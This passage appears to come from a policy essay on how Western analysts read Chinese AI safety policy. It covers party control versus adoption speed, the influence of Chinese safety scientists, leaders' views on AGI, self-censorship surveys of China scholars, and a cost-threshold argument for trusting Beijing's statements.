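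Lee says the American debate is about safety versus speed, meaning how fast AI should advance compared with people's ability to test and secure it, while the Chinese debate is about control versus speed. The party worries that the spread of AI will weaken its command of information, data and social order, but it also wants everyone to adopt AI quickly. The State Council's "AI+" plan aims for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and similar products by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

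Lee puts the Ministry of State Security and the CAC on the side that wants control, and the state planning agency and the industry ministry on the side that wants speed. The division is rough, as she says, because the industry ministry helped issue the rules on labelling AI content and the CAC supervises the committee behind the safety framework. Lee also asks whose control Xi means when he calls for "human control" of AI.

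Her clearest evidence is Chen Yixin's essay, which begins with political security and recommends stronger party leadership rather than slower development. But Chen is a security minister, so he would be expected to begin there. *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a Straits Times column by Catherine Thorbecke, draws a similar lesson from the same week. It argues that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart, though Beijing may have other fears too.

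Samm Sacks of the think tank New America answers the cruder version of this argument in a *Financial Times* column, which the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan printed in Arabic as *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* (2026). She often hears that American researchers want to protect humanity while China wants only to protect the party, and she says people use this as an excuse to block new safeguards in the United States. She accepts that censorship is central to Chinese AI regulation, but she writes that a September report on frontier risks with links to the CAC could pass at first glance for an American or European safety memo. The report covers risks from attacks on power, transport and health care to a catastrophic loss of control over superintelligence, and it calls for evaluations before deployment.

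Sacks also has evidence that Chinese regulators enforce non-political rules. Last summer, companies told her they were worried about complying with a new regulation on companion chatbots, which deals with self-harm and suicide. Some had withdrawn their AI agents from app stores. The party-state has its own reasons to respond to public anger, as when taxi drivers in Wuhan protested against Baidu's driverless cars, but users are safer whatever its motives.

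So the claim that *anquan* means only the party's security is wrong. Sheehan had said as much in the interview in Colville's *How China Thinks About AI Safety* (2024). He said that China and the West had for years used the same word for fundamentally different things, but that their scientists might now be talking about the same thing in one emerging area.

A narrower version of Colville's argument still holds. A model has to pass the content tests before a company can legally launch it in China, but the framework that covers loss of control is voluntary. A July 2026 Carnegie Endowment paper argues that the existing system of registration, testing and technical standards, which it describes as flexible and the most extensive in the world, offers an opportunity. Regulators could presumably use the same system to test for dangerous capabilities. If the CAC ever refused to register a model for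 helping with weapons or resisting shutdown, that would resolve much of the disagreement between the two sides.

### Do the worried experts matter?

The Carnegie Endowment's history of CnAISDA calls the experts behind it "policy entrepreneurs" and traces their cause to a few scientists in the late 2010s. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* makes the broader claim that scholars' debates inspire and frame Chinese policy, and that not all of it comes from Xi. In the interview with Colville, Sheehan called Andrew Yao one of the computer scientists the government listens to most. Many of China's leading AI scientists and founders took Yao's special class at Tsinghua. But Sheehan acknowledged that outsiders have to infer whether Yao's warnings reach the top, and said "we don't really know" how well the leaders understand AI.

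Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, describes an apparent success for experts. Economists and engineers complained that provinces were wasting money on duplicate AI projects. In July 2025 Xi asked officials whether every province should really be developing AI, computing power and electric vehicles. Fu concludes that the leadership increasingly takes the critics' concerns into account.

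The order of events makes this less convincing. Wang Yong and Pan Helin, two of the economists Fu quotes on the subject, appeared in a newspaper at the end of August, a month after Xi had spoken, so they may have been following him, though others had complained earlier in the year. Even if the experts did persuade Xi, wasted money is a much easier subject than human extinction, because leaders can fix waste without giving up anything they want.

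Lee doubts that the scientists who worry about frontier risk have much power. They have a base at Shanghai AI Laboratory and allies in the science ministry, which helped issue trial rules on ethics reviews. But she thinks they have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries. She also finds little sign in the Chinese military's public doctrine that anyone there wants restraint. Several of the people who know CnAISDA best share some of this doubt, and wrote in AI Frontiers that it faces obstacles to turning ambition into influence.

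The harshest assessment came from Lao Mein, a pseudonymous writer in China. His *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* appeared in April 2023 on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers. Some Western readers had taken a new Chinese guideline on AI as a sign that Beijing might join a treaty to limit the technology. Lao Mein called the guideline a PR statement that nobody in China was talking about. He argued that a country can regulate its nuclear power stations without offering to give up nuclear weapons, and that Chinese scientists had learned to use whatever words Western journals liked. He asked readers to imagine a scientist telling a friend in the Politburo that some well-meaning Americans wanted a treaty limiting AI while their government was trying to cripple China's AI industry.

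He described the safety community as tiny. Its online forums were mostly for expatriates and people outside China. The one significant organisation was Anyuan, which foreigners know as Concordia AI, and the founder of the only technical group was paying for the work himself. A month later, in *AI Safety in China: Part 2*, he guessed that 10 to 20 people in the country had jobs in AI safety.

Readers disagreed with him in several ways:

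- One who had done business in China thought that its leaders might be unusually easy to persuade, because most were engineers who liked technical arguments and could act quickly once they had decided. Lao Mein fully endorsed this reply.
- Another, who had left China by 2015, said that the country was too varied for such generalisations. A Chinese magazine had recently interviewed this reader about AI safety, and the article had drawn more than 100,000 views on WeChat and only positive comments.
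- A third complained that the post had almost no evidence or links, and thought that domestic regulation was at least some sign of willingness to cooperate.

The third reader was right about the evidence. Lao Mein also looked for AI safety mainly among people connected with effective altruism, a Western movement that he thought most Chinese people found repellent. He therefore missed scientists such as Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, who had published their paper on the dangers of advanced AI two years earlier. He expected that China would still have no AI safety field in five years if nothing changed. Now, three years later, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zeng's institute in Beijing test models for frontier risks, and DeepSeek has a policy on those risks.

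His scene with the Politburo member has held up better. Xi has now spoken about loss of control, so somebody evidently raised the subject. But there is still no sign that anyone has persuaded the leadership to accept a limit on Chinese AI.

Much of this dispute comes from using "influence" to mean two things. The scientists have had some influence on official language, and phrases about human control have moved from an advisory committee to Xi. They have had little visible influence on how fast the state wants people to adopt AI. Concordia's Kwan Yee Ng and Brian Tse took the optimistic side on the Carnegie Council podcast *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), whose summary says that the government and AI community are well aware of the risks and are working to tackle them. A year earlier, Lao Mein had called the field almost nonexistent. The two accounts contradict each other less than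 they seem to, because Lao Mein was counting jobs while Ng and Tse were describing awareness.

### Do Chinese leaders expect very powerful AI?

Before asking whether Beijing is sincere about loss of control, it helps to know whether Beijing thinks AI could become powerful enough for that to happen. A leader who thinks AI will just be better factory software has no reason to fear losing control of it.

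Rinehart (2025), in *China's AI Strategy*, says that Chinese policymakers care about adoption, not artificial general intelligence (AGI). The official headline on the Politburo's April 2025 study session called for an "application-oriented" approach. Rinehart also reports that Harry Krejsa of Carnegie Mellon University asked at a Washington event why America's lead in AI hadn't done more to destabilise relations, since Xi should find that lead nearly intolerable if he believed what American laboratories say about AI transforming the economy. One answer is that Xi didn't believe the laboratories' claims.

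Sheehan gave Thompson a related answer in September 2026. He said that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries, and that China's leaders now care about it far more than any other technology. But China's political leadership hasn't treated each new result as a clue to whether AGI is near, the way Americans in the field long have.

Chorzempa called himself an outlier for thinking that Chinese companies take AGI and self-improving AI more seriously than most people believe. Moonshot, like DeepSeek, names AGI as a goal, and other companies have talked on earnings calls about unleashing self-improvement. His view doesn't really contradict Sheehan's, because he was talking about companies and Sheehan was talking about politicians.

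Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab thinks many Chinese researchers expect AGI but tend to imagine it emerging slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world, while Americans imagine software that rapidly improves itself. Each view suits its country's strengths, since China has factories but too few advanced chips, and America has the reverse. If she is right, a Chinese scientist could believe in AGI and still find American fears of a sudden takeover far-fetched.

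Some of the Chinese scepticism that foreigners cite is about chatbots, not AI in general. Sun Weimin, the CAC's chief engineer, said in 2025 that large models were overhyped and far from real production tools. Zhu Songchun called the field chaotic in substance, but he directs a state-backed programme to develop AGI. Fu also cites a survey in which most Chinese experts had negative views of large language models, but it came out before China released its first chatbot.

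The evidence has changed since September. In November, *Qiushi* warned of an "intelligence explosion". The warning is slightly ambiguous, because some Chinese readers take the journal's phrase (智能爆发) to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. Writing after the warning, jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies now expect AGI but not superintelligence.

Leaders could also expect very powerful AI and remain calm because they trust the state to stop it. In The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), Lily Kuo writes that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by simply pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and detaining whoever was responsible. A government that confident could believe in superintelligence and still ignore warnings about it, though it might be wrong about its ability to shut one down.

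### What the watchers bring with them

Knowledge of Chinese explains less of the disagreement than one might expect. Nearly all of the 18 footnotes in MIRI's memo about Chinese intentions cite English pages or translations, which is a weakness. But Sheehan worked in China for six years and Colville was a journalist in Beijing for three, and they still interpret the word *anquan* differently.

Access to China helps researchers, but it is also something they could lose. Sheehan spoke at Shanghai's World AI Conference in 2024 and said afterwards that its organisers had wanted foreigners there to show that China was open and responsible. The visit also corrected his view of Chinese regulation and made it less favourable. He had expected from the texts that the CAC was easing its hold on AI companies, but entrepreneurs told him that it was still constantly testing their models.

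Critics have long suspected that American specialists soften their conclusions to stay welcome in China, and many specialists strongly deny it. CSIS's *Self-Censorship Among China Hands* (2018), the announcement of a public discussion, says both sides relied on anecdotes until Greitens and Truex surveyed the field.

For *Repressive Experiences among China Scholars* (2019), Greitens and Truex emailed a survey to 1,967 social scientists and historians in North America, Western Europe, Australia, New Zealand and Hong Kong in 2018. The survey asked mainly about the previous ten years, and 562 people (28.6%) completed it.

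| What scholars reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Authorities had invited them to "tea" | 9% |
| Authorities had warned a colleague about their work | 12% |
| They had trouble getting a visa | 5% |
| They believed that China had banned them | 2% |
| An archive had denied them access (archive users only) | 26% |
| They considered their research sensitive | 67% |
| Nobody had ever told them directly that it was sensitive | 68% |
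| They thought self-censorship was a concern for the field | 68% |

Only six people reported an outright visa refusal; more often the visa never arrived. Greitens and Truex suggest that a long ban can free a scholar to speak, because they have nothing left to lose, while a minor visa problem may make someone more careful. Most scholars considered their work sensitive, although 57% had suffered none of the 13 kinds of repression in the survey, so uncertainty seems to cause much of their caution.

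The last row of the table doesn't mean that 68% admitted to censoring themselves. Many respondents said they left things out to protect the people they had interviewed. Many also thought that it was wrong to censor their research but that they didn't have to criticise China in public, especially outside their own subject. They considered pressure from China less important than the ordinary pressures of academic life.

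The survey is a poor guide to people who study Chinese AI. Only 37 of the 562 respondents worked at think tanks or non-profit organisations, and the questions didn't cover AI. The survey is also old, and Truex wrote only that such incidents were rare "at the time" in *Researching China in Hard Times*. Ito, Lim and colleagues (2025) adapted it for scholars in Japan in *Researching China from Japan*. *Research Constraints and Scholarly Response* describes a significant contraction in access since the more open years.

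Policy aims probably matter more than access in disputes about AI. MIRI wants an international agreement, which would be pointless to seek if China would never sign. Concordia's work matters more to foreigners if China is serious about safety. Lee's employer, the Special Competitive Studies Project, works on keeping the United States ahead in technology. American companies have interests too. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement in which Alexandr Wang of Scale AI told President Trump that America must win the "AI war". Transformer argues that the story of a race serves the companies that tell it.

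None of this makes anyone wrong, but remarks that are inconvenient for the speaker deserve extra weight, whether they come from China watchers or Chinese experts. One example is Clark's remark that China shares his safety concerns, since his company campaigns for tighter controls on China's access to chips. Another is Lee's admission that companies' safety work "is real".

### How much error each side will risk

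Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. In the interview with Sheehan, Colville said that only a few of China's top leaders had a scientific or technical education, while the LessWrong reader thought most were engineers. A list of the leaders' degrees would show who was closer. Researchers could also find out whether registration tests ever cover weapons or loss of control, and could repeat Colville's tests on this year's models.

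Others would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts, because watchers fear different mistakes. One mistake is to trust a China that doesn't mean what it says. The other is to dismiss a China that does. Someone who wants to keep the expected loss low should act on China's words only if the chance that they are sincere is greater than:

cost of wrongly trusting ÷ (cost of wrongly trusting + cost of wrongly dismissing)

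Suppose one analyst thinks dismissing a sincere China would be nine times as bad as trusting an insincere one, because the world would lose its chance to prevent a catastrophe. That analyst would favor trusting China if the chance that it is sincere were above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10%. Another thinks misplaced trust would be four times as bad as misplaced dismissal, because America would lose its lead, so the second analyst's threshold is 4 ÷ (4 + 1), or 80%. With these invented numbers, two analysts who both put the chance of sincerity at 40% could recommend opposite policies and each think the other naive about China.

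China watchers also disagree about how much harm misplaced trust would do. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that if America loses the AI race to China, it's all over. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a decisive advantage, and that nuclear security experts have a hard time accepting the idea. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, calls it "complete BS" that China would race ahead if America slowed down. If he is right, a slowdown would hurt America much less than opponents of a slowdown fear, but his confidence alone is a weak basis for policy.

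A modest first step lowers the threshold for everyone. If the second analyst thinks setting up an incident channel that China ignores would be only a quarter as bad as a missed chance, the threshold falls from 80% to 20%, and 40% is enough. That may be why people who disagree sharply about Chinese motives often agree about talking. Colville calls international cooperation "a must", and Wong and Fedasiuk want Washington to join the negotiations on AI rules so that Beijing doesn't write them alone. They would disagree with MIRI as soon as the talks turned to what America should give up.
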